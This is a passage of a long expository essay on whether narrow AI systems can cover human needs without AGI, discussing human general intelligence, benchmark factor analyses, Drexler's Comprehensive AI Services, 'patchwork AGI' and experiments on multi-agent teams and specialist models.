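Hassabis's other reason is much better. He finds it amazing that humans invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence of what people have done rather than what they could do with unlimited paper. It also poses a problem for Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that we adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", because we did not evolve to design airliners. They could reply that engineers rely on abilities that evolution did favour, such as spatial reasoning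 and planning. But if those abilities are enough to produce a 747, calling them "specialised" doesn't imply much of a limit.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of things. They differ over what to compare humans with. Humans are extremely narrow relative to all computable tasks, but extremely broad relative to any other animal or any chess program. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that humans do not satisfy any formal notion of generality, and that "human-level intelligence" is only a sociological comparison. But we need a comparison with people to judge whether machines can take over what people do.

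### Do human abilities go together?

People who are good at one kind of mental task are usually good at others, as we might expect if they had one all-purpose ability. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman described the positive correlations between different mental tests and attributed them to a general factor, *g*. Psychologists estimate *g* by factor analysis, a method for finding a few unseen quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores.

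*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* applied this method to four tests taken by thousands of British volunteers. The tests correlated with one another at about 0.30 to 0.41, and the general factor accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in scores. A test of completing visual patterns correlated with the factor at 0.55, and a test of matching symbols to digits correlated with it at 0.63. If the two tests shared only this factor, they should correlate with each other at 0.55 × 0.63, or about 0.35, which is within the observed range.

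The share is typically 40 to 60 per cent, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* notes that when the same people take two different sets of tests, the two estimates of *g* agree closely, so the factor is not just a product of the tests psychologists choose. Its cause is unknown. It may be a real mental ability that improves performance on every test, or merely a summary of how people perform. *g versus c* reports that low, zero and even negative correlations appear in many sets of test data.

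However, *g* describes differences between people, not the range of things people can do. Among a thousand cars of different ages, those that accelerate well probably also brake and steer well, so a statistician could extract a general factor of car quality even though none of the cars can fly. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports something similar to *g* in pigeons, which aren't regarded as general-purpose thinkers. The factor is therefore weak evidence that humans are general, and its absence would have been weak evidence against it.

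Research on transfer, the effect of learning one task on performance at another, more strongly supports the view that humans are specialised. Chess masters and expert musicians are more intelligent than average, so some researchers hoped that chess or music lessons would make children better at other things. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined many studies and found small to moderate benefits for children's cognitive skills and schoolwork, but the benefits were smaller in better-designed studies. Many of the weaker studies had no active control group, a group of children who spend the same time on another absorbing activity. Without one, a researcher can't separate the effect of chess from the effect of doing something new with an enthusiastic teacher.

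A later review, *Cognitive Training*, covered memory exercises, video games and music. In comparisons with active control groups, training had almost no effect on skills very different from those trained. There were too few good studies of chess to be sure, but those also suggested no effect. Training does often help with very similar tasks. Of 16 meta-analyses that *Training Willpower* examined, ten found improvements on tasks that use the same mental process as the training, and only four found improvements on less similar tasks.

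So Carlsen's years of practice probably did little for his algebra. But these studies tested whether learning chess improves a child's algebra, not whether a child can learn both, as most children can. People seem to gain only narrow skills from any one course of training, but they can train for many different things. A collection of narrow machines could easily copy the narrow gains, but the ability to train for something new let human computers become programmers.

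Psychologists also disagree about whether the mind has any general-purpose machinery. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides compared it to "hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers", each of which evolved to solve a particular kind of problem. One argument for this view, as *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* explains it, is that a mechanism with no specialised knowledge would have to consider every conceivable action, and its owner would never get round to doing anything. Steven Pinker compared the modular mind to a Swiss army knife, with a separate blade for each job. (Oddly, Kevin Kelly uses the same knife to illustrate general intelligence, because it does many things fairly well and none of them very well.)

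The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who made mental modules famous, applied the idea mainly to perception and language, and thought that reasoning and problem-solving were not modular. *Darwin in Mind* also rejects the idea that the whole mind consists of modules. It points out that animals as different as honeybees, goldfish and humans learn by association in much the same way, whatever they are learning about. One simple equation, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, accounts for the results of hundreds of experiments on these animals. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (Pietraszewski and Wertz, 2021) argues that the entire debate is confused because the participants describe the mind at different levels of analysis without noticing.

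Whether the human mind is modular matters little for our question. A mind made of a thousand modules could still do a very wide range of things, just as the four-program hospital could do more than its dosing program. If the modular view is right, it shows that specialised parts can add up to human-like breadth, but not that they can do so without becoming a general intelligence, since the human mind is itself one.

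### Do the abilities of AI systems go together?

Researchers have done the same kind of analysis on AI models, using benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in place of mental tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026 with complete results on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model with one setting for how hard it should work on each problem. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79, about twice as high as in the UK Biobank tests. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) got a similar result from 156 models and ten benchmarks, with a single factor explaining 75 per cent of the total variation.

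These figures may reflect the mix of old and new models on leaderboards, rather than AI models having more general intelligence than people do. Similarly, if children aged four to 18 took tests of reading, arithmetic and drawing, their scores would correlate very strongly because the older children would be better at everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though with only 96 configurations the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded that the dominant factor on a different leaderboard was mostly a proxy for model size. Human populations have no equivalent of this, because people do not differ tenfold in their number of neurons.

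A single score also leaves out some differences between models. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work from their results on the other 11. The average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variation, and using three factors raised this to 81 per cent. This advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports that one number predicts most results well, but it describes an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, "Claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models. A model high in Claudiness is strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

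In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the benchmark scores of more than 4,000 models and chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that gains on one benchmark can accompany losses on another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that AI systems differ more in overall ability than in their pattern of strengths and weaknesses. They were generally strongest in language, factual memory and social understanding, and weakest in planning, working out the means to a goal, and keeping track of objects out of sight.

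The leaderboards in all these studies contain only language models, which developers train on broad data. Specialists such as AlphaFold and the best chess programs are missing because they can't attempt most of the questions. If somebody added a few hundred such systems and scored them zero on everything outside their fields, the correlations would fall sharply. The studies show that abilities go together in broadly trained systems, but AlphaFold shows that they don't have to.

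### Easy for people, hard for machines

The best language models are good at most things, but they have strange gaps. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for these gaps with 544 questions that people find easy. (This is Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, not the essayist.) One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four near-copies. The strictest score is the probability that a model will give 16 correct answers in a row, four to each question in a family.

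OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 per cent of questions right on a single try. On the strict score it got 92.4 per cent, and the top five models averaged 85.8 per cent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers from all 18 models. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

Astra's errors look more like blind spots than carelessness. In four tries at each question, it was right at least once on 97.9 per cent of questions and all four times on 97.5 per cent, so trying again almost never helped. Such blind spots are narrow, and a model that miscounts the mugs in one picture can generally count them in others. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it usually failed on just one and answered the other three correctly every time.

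People and models also do badly on different types of question. People were least accurate on mathematical and symbolic questions and most accurate on visual ones, and the order was reversed for the models. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Counting objects was among the easiest types for people and the hardest for models, but the models almost always solved the logic puzzles that people got wrong most often.

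The test is deliberately unfair to AI. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model had failed it during development, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. They also dropped any family of questions if fewer than three out of four people had solved its original question. Even so, individual people got only 90.8 per cent of the remaining original questions right, worse than the best models did on a single try. One early question asked about an event that had never happened, and three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty.

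People and AI models are hard to put on one scale of intelligence, because the tasks that are hard for one are often easy for the other. A single number works fairly well for comparing language models with each other, because newer ones tend to be better at nearly everything.

### General, but not on a single scale

These results fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that there is no neutral way to weigh different goals against each other. On their account, an intelligence is more general if it can cope with a wider range of goals and environments, so generality is real and comes in degrees. But if one person gave every kind of task a weight and calculated that a system had an intelligence of 3.56, another could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different number.

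Suppose, for example, that system A scores 9 for language and 4 for vision, and system B scores 6 and 8. If both abilities count equally, B wins by 7 to 6.5. If language counts for 70 per cent, A wins by 7.5 to 6.6. Neither ranking is wrong, but a third system that scores 3 and 2 comes last whatever the weights are, because it is worse than A and B at both abilities.

Intelligence has many dimensions, but machines could surpass us on one after another until they are ahead on all of them. Kevin Kelly overlooked this when he wrote that having many dimensions makes "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a Princeton CITP blog post replying to his essay, compares intelligence to playing centre field, which takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting. Every professional centre fielder is better than the blogger at all of these, and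 so is plainly the better player. A commenter objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs, but have no such list for intelligence. Lacking a list makes it difficult to verify that a machine is ahead in everything, but doesn't make the idea meaningless.

The distinction between narrow and general systems holds even without a sharp break between them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They also warn against drawing conclusions from single failures. Optical illusions fool people in ways that might look ridiculous to a being immune to them, but nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, a language model's failure to count some coffee mugs doesn't prove that it is narrow.

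### Does it follow that narrow machines are enough?

Humans currently do the work that humans need done, and they aren't universally intelligent, so the work doesn't require universal intelligence. But universal intelligence is an extremely demanding goal that hardly anybody in the dispute was defending, so the argument for narrow AI needs more than the fact that humans aren't universal.

Humans fall within the vast range between a chess program and a universal intelligence, so the fact that they aren't universal doesn't mean narrow machines can do their work. Suppose a person could learn 600 of the 1,000 tasks that people need done, while a chess program can do one. Both numbers are practically zero as a share of 10^308 possible functions, which makes the person and the program look equally specialised, but the person can learn 60 per cent of the 1,000 tasks and the program can do only 0.1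 per cent. The argument relies on an unstated switch between these two meanings of "specialised".

The only system known to have covered human needs so far is a population of beings who can each learn a very wide range of tasks. AGI, as defined at the start, means a machine with about that range. Humans are therefore evidence that something like AGI is sufficient to cover human needs, but not that something much narrower would be.

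They aren't evidence against it, either. Few people use their full range of abilities at work. A radiologist doesn't lay pipes, for example. A society can therefore meet most of its needs on any given day with people who are each doing a few things. The research on transfer supports the case for narrow AI more than Carlsen does. If most skills are separate and people have to learn each one by itself, a machine may be able to match one skill without having the others.

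But jobs also draw on abilities that workers don't learn on the job. The radiologist and the plumber both understand what a worried customer is trying to say, notice when something in the room looks wrong, and know when to stop and ask. A machine that takes over a whole job needs some of these abilities too, and engineers can't assume they will be easier to build just because the job title is narrow.

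People's ability to learn tasks they don't do today also matters when the work changes. A hospital can buy a program that reads scans without settling whether humans are general. But if it later switches to a new kind of scanner whose images the program can't interpret, it can train a radiologist to read them.

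## Could many narrow systems be joined into one that does everything?

People can retrain, as a radiologist does when a new scanner arrives. To replace them, a collection of narrow systems needs a way to add skills that none of its members has. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most detailed account of how this could work, in a proposal called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). An AI service is a bounded function that an AI system performs for a user or another system, such as translating a document. The collection can become comprehensive because one of its services develops new ones.

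### Why divide the work?

Drexler starts from human organisations. A chemical company can do things that none of its employees could do alone, because they have learned different subjects and do different jobs. One person can study organic chemistry while another studies financial management, since the subjects have little in common. The separation also helps at work. Somebody has to coordinate the chemists, accountants and engineers, but Drexler argues that this takes knowledge that overlaps only slightly with theirs.

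He expects AI to divide up work for similar reasons. In his view, putting every skill into a single system would only hide the divisions inside it. One of his examples is a translation system from 2017 that contained thousands of small neural networks called experts. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts all had the same design and nobody assigned them specialities, but during training they came to specialise in different features of the text. The technique let developers make a model up to 1,000 times larger with little extra computation.

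This shows that dividing labour is useful, but not that the parts have to be separate products. The manager and the experts were parts of one network, and a company could use the same technique to build a single very broad model. People divide up knowledge partly because they learn slowly and can't copy what they know into each other's heads, whereas developers can copy software as often as they like.

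### Tiles and gaps

Drexler pictures a task space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of it, like a tile on a floor. A program that translates any text between 50 languages covers a large region, while one that translates only Danish patents covers a small one. Tasks that no service can do fall in the gaps. Coverage is the share of needed tasks that at least one service can do.

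A computer can use this picture if it represents each task and service as a vector, or list of numbers. Neural networks already turn sentences, photographs and molecules into vectors of tens to thousands of numbers, giving similar things similar vectors. Drexler suggests training networks to do this for tasks and services together, so that the system can find a service by searching for the vector nearest to the task's. Having many services to search needn't be a problem, since the online retailer Alibaba was already matching customers with products this way on a scale of billions.

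A simple example with two-number vectors shows the method. The first number is positive for work with pictures and negative for work with text, and the second is positive for medicine and negative for law. The system has three services: a scan reader at (4, 3), a program that summarises clinical notes at (−4, 3), and a contract checker at (−4, −3). A doctor asks the system to find a fracture in an X-ray, and this request has the vector (3, 4).

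The most common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To calculate it, the system multiplies the vectors' first numbers together, then their second numbers, adds the two results, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The answer is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Every vector here has a length of 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². The similarity between the X-ray request and the scan reader is therefore (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25, or 0.96.

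| Service | Vector | Similarity to X-ray request (3, 4) | Similarity to logo request (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reader | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0 |
| Note summariser | (−4, 3) | 0 | −0.96 |
| Contract checker | (−4, −3) | −0.96 | 0 |

If the system accepts any match above 0.8, it sends the X-ray to the scan reader. Next, a company asks whether its new logo looks too much like a registered trademark. This is a legal question about pictures, so its vector is (3, −4). No service scores above 0, so the system has nowhere to send the request.

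Drexler proposes filling gaps with a system that trains new services on demand. It might adapt the nearest existing service, or train a new network on thousands of past trademark decisions. The new service would then get its own place in the task space, near (3, −4), and the next company with a new logo would get a quick answer. He describes the training system as a broad tile that is slow and expensive to use the first time. If no known training method works, the request goes to automated AI research as a backstop, which would search for new network designs, training methods and data. He expects this research system to consist of narrower services too.

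This addresses the problem that needs change and a fixed set of machines can't keep up, but it leaves the hardest part of the job to the backstops. Unlike a program that compares trademarks, a system that can produce a competent program for almost any request is not narrow in any ordinary sense.

### Is the nearest service the best one?

Matching by closeness works only if the service with the nearest vector also does the task well. *AgentSearchBench* (2026) tested this with 9,759 real AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly choose an action and use the result to choose the next. The similarity between an agent's description and a task was a poor guide to how well the agent did it. Giving the candidates even a few trial tasks improved the ranking substantially. Drexler wanted vectors whose distances predict performance, so the result counts against matching by description rather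 than against his whole scheme. It does suggest that the services have to be tested before the map is useful.

In *LLM Agents Factory*, Belov, Kovtun and colleagues (2026) built a system much like Drexler's diagram. They combined 691 Wikipedia categories with 40 roles, such as planner and verifier, to produce more than 20,000 agent profiles. The system picks a profile for each question by cosine similarity and can use a general-purpose one when no specialist fits. This raised accuracy from 81.9 to 82.3 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and from 84.7 to 85.6 per cent on a broader set of problems. On a harder set, accuracy stayed at 68.5 per cent.

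The gains are probably small because the 20,000 specialists all run on one general language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A profile only specifies that model's role and the tools it may use. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about matching, but it can't support the claim that separate narrow systems are enough.

### Who assigns and checks the work?

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a collection of services to open a second branch. Separate services can read the lease, apply for the loan and advertise for cooks. But something has to identify these tasks and notice conflicts between them, such as a lease that forbids deep frying and a loan application for a fish-and-chip shop.

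In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objects that combining services to do arbitrary new tasks would take a broad understanding of the world, even if every service were narrow. He guesses that Drexler would reply that the overseer combining them could also consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with an undivided one.

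*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) offers some evidence for Ngo's side. It gave AI agents a registry of 511 tools and recorded which ones they found and used. Two of Anthropic's Claude models found almost the same share of the tools they needed, 87 and 88 per cent, and each called about 81 per cent of them. Yet their success rates differed by about 15 percentage points, a gap that must have come mostly from how they used the tools. Matching tools to tasks still matters for weaker models, one of which found only 70 per cent of the tools it needed.

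A coordinator can be simple if people have divided up the task beforehand. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents 588 test problems about investors and share prices, which typically ask which investor could first have reached a certain profit. In the team of agents that the researchers designed, a language model puts the question into a standard form. An ordinary computer program then sends each investor's data to agents that look up prices and do sums, and compares their answers. This team was more accurate and cheaper than teams that AI systems had designed for the same problems.

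The program can coordinate without understanding anything because the researchers had already worked out the steps, as de Prony's mathematicians did for the people who added and subtracted. As a result, it can answer only this kind of question. Such a system stays narrow even on the collective reading, but each new kind of problem needs another designer.

### Losing the thread

Ngo also doubts that every task can be divided among separate services. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations, essays and years of background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He can't see how one service could understand an idea and pass that understanding to another service that writes the essay.

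He accepts that an AGI might have parts, as a brain does. He objects to requiring parts whose jobs people can specify and understand, because people aren't good at finding the best way to divide up thinking. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, makes a related point in his summary of Drexler's report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained on a whole task at once beat systems with separate stages that people had designed. Shah expects collections of services to arrive first, since they need less computing power, but thinks a single general agent would then outperform them at most tasks.

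Services also share needs. The note summariser and the contract checker both have to understand English, and building that ability twice is wasteful. Ngo argues that if many services need the same abilities, merging them into one system will be more efficient, especially if that system can also pick up new tasks quickly; such a system would be AGI.

In a comment under Shah's summary, Wei Dai gives an example of a service that would be hard to keep narrow. Predicting how much a new technology will disrupt society is useful, but there are few past cases to learn from, and the next technology may not resemble them. A general reasoner could do it, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. In the extreme case, somebody discovers one learning algorithm that can master every task. Each service could then run a copy of that algorithm, and the services would be separate in little more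 than name.

In his 2019 report, Drexler thought it unlikely that many narrow systems would be joined into one that does everything. He expected diminishing returns from applying one system to all of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what generalising on that scale would mean. This part of his report has held up least well.

These objections are mostly about which design would win, but the losing design could still be good enough. Ngo himself finds it plausible that services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as they do. One can accept nearly everything else he says and still argue that narrow machines could cover most needs.

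### Drexler after large language models

OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model a month after Drexler's report. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still endorses much of the report but argues that it missed the importance of foundation models. The post's author had come away from the report picturing developers training a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, instead of adapting a broad one.

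Drexler reviewed his report in the same year and conceded part of this. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could provide many different services. He had also argued that a single general system would be harder to build than a collection of specialised ones, and he now thought language models had weakened this argument considerably but not refuted it.

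Drexler nevertheless thought the services model fitted the new situation well. Companies were fine-tuning general models and instructing them for particular jobs, so generality had made specialisation easier. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and eventually work much like general agents that do as people intend. That comes close to granting Ngo's point about the overseer, although Drexler expected such services to be easier to monitor and control than a single general agent.

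His revised picture does not satisfy the construction reading of "without AGI", because the specialised services exist only because of a broad model. It can still satisfy the single-system reading if the broad model falls short of AGI.

### Would the whole thing be AGI?

Drexler writes that integrated, extensible AI services would themselves be general artificial intelligence. He says this view differs from the usual picture of AGI mainly in its terminology, in being more concrete, and in not assuming that general intelligence has to belong to a single agent. Shah explains that creating a service is itself a task, so a collection of services that includes one for creating new ones can eventually do any task, and "comprehensive" means much the same as "general".

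Drexler's plan is the most developed one for covering everything with bounded parts. It tries to avoid a single general agent, which he thinks would add little value, but it still involves general intelligence. People who cite him in support of the narrow-AI argument can say that no single system in his plan is generally intelligent, but he concedes that the systems are when taken together. This applies only if they are "integrated" and "extensible", so a list of unconnected products would not qualify.

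Drexler's collection sounds like something people would design, but Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that a similar one might emerge without anybody intending it. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI.

They give the example of a report on a company's finances. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results. Together, the agents can produce a report that none of the four could produce alone.

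The network grows for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers supply specialised agents to meet the demand. Agents pass each task to whichever agent has the best skills or tools for it, or split it up if no single agent can do all of it. To do this, they need common standards for finding and calling one another. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol already exist. Tomašev and colleagues think that cheap, easy connections could make the network's abilities grow very quickly, while expensive ones would delay that growth.

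Narrow systems could combine into a general one gradually, as agents add skills one by one, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better coordinating agent. This might also happen without a central coordinator, if agents can buy skills from each other. People might not notice at first, because there is no single system to test. One suggested way to detect it is to watch for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects.

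People could be part of the patchwork too. In the four-program hospital, staff supplied the breadth that the programs lacked. Tomašev and colleagues consider the reverse, in which agents set the goals, coordinate the work and hire people for narrow jobs, such as moving things in the physical world. They would still call this a patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense. So to judge whether a collection that includes people is general, we need to know whether the people are supplying breadth that the programs lack or doing narrow jobs for them.

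Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, models mathematically how agents could come to specialise. Pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to go or give way. If both go, each loses 1 point, and if both give way, each gains 3. If only one goes, it gains 6 and the other gains 2, an average of 4. Agents that choose at random, each going half the time, average only 2.5, so agents do better on average when some are known for going and others for giving way. In the model, stable roles appear once a combination of memory, mental capacity, clear signals and shared conventions passes a threshold. Depending on the conventions, they can appear one after another or all at once without obvious warning. This gives the patchwork hypothesis a possible mechanism for specialisation, but it is not evidence that real agents with different roles could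 do more.

### How well do teams of agents work?

A financial report is an unusually favourable example of a task for combined systems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving both the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On web research, a team whose members exchanged messages directly did 9.2 per cent better. But on a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

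This is roughly what Ngo's objection predicts. Finance questions split into parts that agents can work on separately, while the parts of a plan have to fit together. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one record, whereas team members have to condense what they know into messages and lose some of it. Checking also limited errors, which multiplied about 17-fold in teams whose members worked independently, compared with about fourfold in teams with a coordinator that checked the work. Kim and colleagues could use features of the task and the team to pick the best arrangement in 87 per cent of new cases, but those features explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance.

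Teams of agents tended not to be worth using once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks. If this pattern holds for newer models, then as single models improve, combining narrow systems will have an advantage on fewer and fewer tasks.

Many reports of successful teams rest on an unfair comparison. A team of five agents that debate for two rounds calls the model about ten times, but researchers often compare it with one model that answers once. A fairer method is to let the single model answer several times and take its most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies with this in mind. In one set of results, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5 per cent. A vote among the five agents' answers before any debate gave 74.7 per cent. Across the nine studies,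 teams scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than single models given several attempts or a matched budget.

He also proves that if all the agents start with the same information, discussion cannot add to it and only lets them think for longer. Discussion can add information when the agents have seen different things. For example, a lamp might be on when an odd number of its three switches are up, with three agents each seeing a different switch. Any two agents who pool what they know can do no better than chance at guessing whether the lamp is on, but all three together can be certain.

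Even then, the agents have to share the right information and draw the right conclusion from it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a four-option question among several agents, their debates produced worse results than random guessing.

Letting AI design the teams hasn't solved the problem so far. Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six systems that do this, and they generally did worse than one model taking a vote among five of its own answers, at up to ten times the cost. Many of the agents' supposedly different roles were redundant. The teams clearly helped only on very hard mathematics problems, and only with the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much stronger models have appeared since and may make better teams, but results for more recent models are mixed. In *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026), three agents based on gpt-oss-120b solved more mathematics problems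 than one did with the same number of calls, but three agents based on Google's gemma-4-31B solved fewer.

Most of these teams consist of copies of one general language model with different instructions. Experiments with them show the overhead of dividing up work, but not whether separately built narrow systems can divide it up successfully. All of them fail the construction reading. If the underlying model isn't an AGI, a successful team supports the single-system reading, since the team can do things that no member can. A team that succeeded at nearly everything would count against the collective reading for the same reason, but none of these experiments comes close.

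### General models with narrow tools

Joining a general model to narrow tools has worked better than joining it to copies of itself. *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (2026) tested language models on 30 of its harder energy problems, with and without software made for that field. All the models did better with the software, and some doubled their accuracy.

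*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a harder job, in which they had to find a suitable specialist model among several, work out how to run it and write the code. One task was to predict how strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, fold up. The general model scored 0 by itself, and the specialist scored 0.735 when the researchers ran it. Agents that finished the task averaged 0.628, closing 85 per cent of the gap. But agents finished in only 62 per cent of runs. On a DNA task, they closed 84 per cent of the gap and finished in 89 per cent of runs.

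A third task, estimating from images how far the light of galaxies has shifted towards red, shows why the share of the gap closed can mislead. The agents closed 75 per cent of it but still did slightly worse than if they had given the average value for every galaxy. That would have scored 0, whereas the agents averaged −0.1 and the general model alone scored −2.7.

The agents were also bad at judging when not to use a specialist. Wiedmann and colleagues included an astronomy specialist that answered 67 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. The general models controlling the agents could answer about 97 per cent without help. The agents still used the specialist in 99.8 per cent of runs, and their average score fell to 68.5 per cent. The same thing happened with a weak medical model. These were open models from the Qwen family, not the strongest available, but a coordinator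 that chooses services by their labels is likely to make this kind of mistake. It could be common, since specialist models aren't always better in their own fields. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) found that a small general model typically beat a chemistry model and a cosmology model on questions from those fields.

These mixed systems are the best support so far for the single-system reading. The general model couldn't fold RNA and the specialist couldn't read the request, but together they did the job. The mixed systems don't support the construction reading, because the part that reads the request, picks the tool and writes the code is a broadly trained language model. They also don't show that a narrow coordinator could replace it.

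Specialised systems must also be able to work with other systems, and narrow training can remove that ability. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) examined a language model trained heavily to write formal mathematical proofs. The original model made correct calls to outside software 89.4 per cent of the time on a standard test, but the specialised version almost never did. Further training on just 100 examples of using tools for proofs raised its score on part of the test from 4.6 to 83.8 per cent, although none of the examples involved the kinds of software in the test.

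## Do specialised systems still beat general ones?

Heavy training on formal proofs made one language model lose almost all of its ability to use other software. A buyer might accept that loss if the training made the model much better at its speciality than a general model. The argument for narrow AI doesn't strictly depend on specialists being better, since a machine only has to do a task acceptably to count towards coverage. But if one general model did every task better than the specialist built for that task, people would have little reason to keep building specialists, except perhaps to save money.

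### What focus gains and what it costs

Goldfeder and colleagues give the main argument for specialised systems. Every model has limited capacity, so one that uses all of it on a single task should do that task better than one that has to cover many others. Breadth can also require a much larger model. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report by Shanghai AI Laboratory on its science model of the same name, mentions a translation model for hundreds of language pairs that was 90 times the size of a model for two languages.

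Tasks can also interfere with each other in training. Suppose a program sorts messages into good news and bad news, and gives the word "positive" a weight, w. In restaurant reviews the word is good news, so the best weight is +1. In medical test results it is usually bad news, so the best weight is −1. If the error on each kind of message is the squared distance from the best weight, the total error is

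(w − 1)² + (w + 1)² = 2w² + 2

The program's combined error on reviews and test results is smallest when the word's weight, w, is 0. The program then ignores the word and has an error of 1 on each kind of message, whereas two separate programs, one for each kind, would have no error. More training doesn't help, because the reviews push the weight up exactly as hard as the test results push it down.

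Engineers call this negative transfer. A larger program could avoid it by recognising each kind of message and keeping a separate weight for it. The Intern-S1-Pro paper warns that mixing scientific data with ordinary text can confuse a model, and it describes a similar solution, which puts a different instruction in front of each kind of data during training.

Training on many tasks can help or hurt for the same reason, which is that what a model learns from one task affects how it handles the others. For example, the word "excellent" is positive in both reviews and test results. A program trained on a million reviews can apply this to a doctor's letter, while a program trained on a few hundred letters may never have seen the word. The effect of adding tasks therefore depends on how much they have in common, and on whether the model is big enough to distinguish between them where they differ.

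### The bitter lesson

In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat those that rely on researchers' knowledge of a field. He called this the "bitter lesson" of AI research. It seems to favour huge general models over carefully designed specialised ones.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but argue that it applies to built-in knowledge, not to specialisation. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the researchers still expect the system to do better if it works only on proteins.

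Chess shows that a general learning method can produce a specialised system. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes a DeepMind neural network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that learned to judge chess positions well enough to reach grandmaster level without searching through future moves. The network only plays chess, but its strength came from training, as Sutton would recommend, rather than from a hand-written method of play.

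The reply doesn't show that focus wins in practice, though. A focused system has an advantage over a general one of the same size and training budget, but general models are often much larger and have much bigger training budgets. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad model might match a specialist if it becomes specialised internally, for example by sending different tasks to different parts of its network. That exception makes their claim hard to test, because they could explain any general model's win by saying it contains a specialist.

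### Science questions

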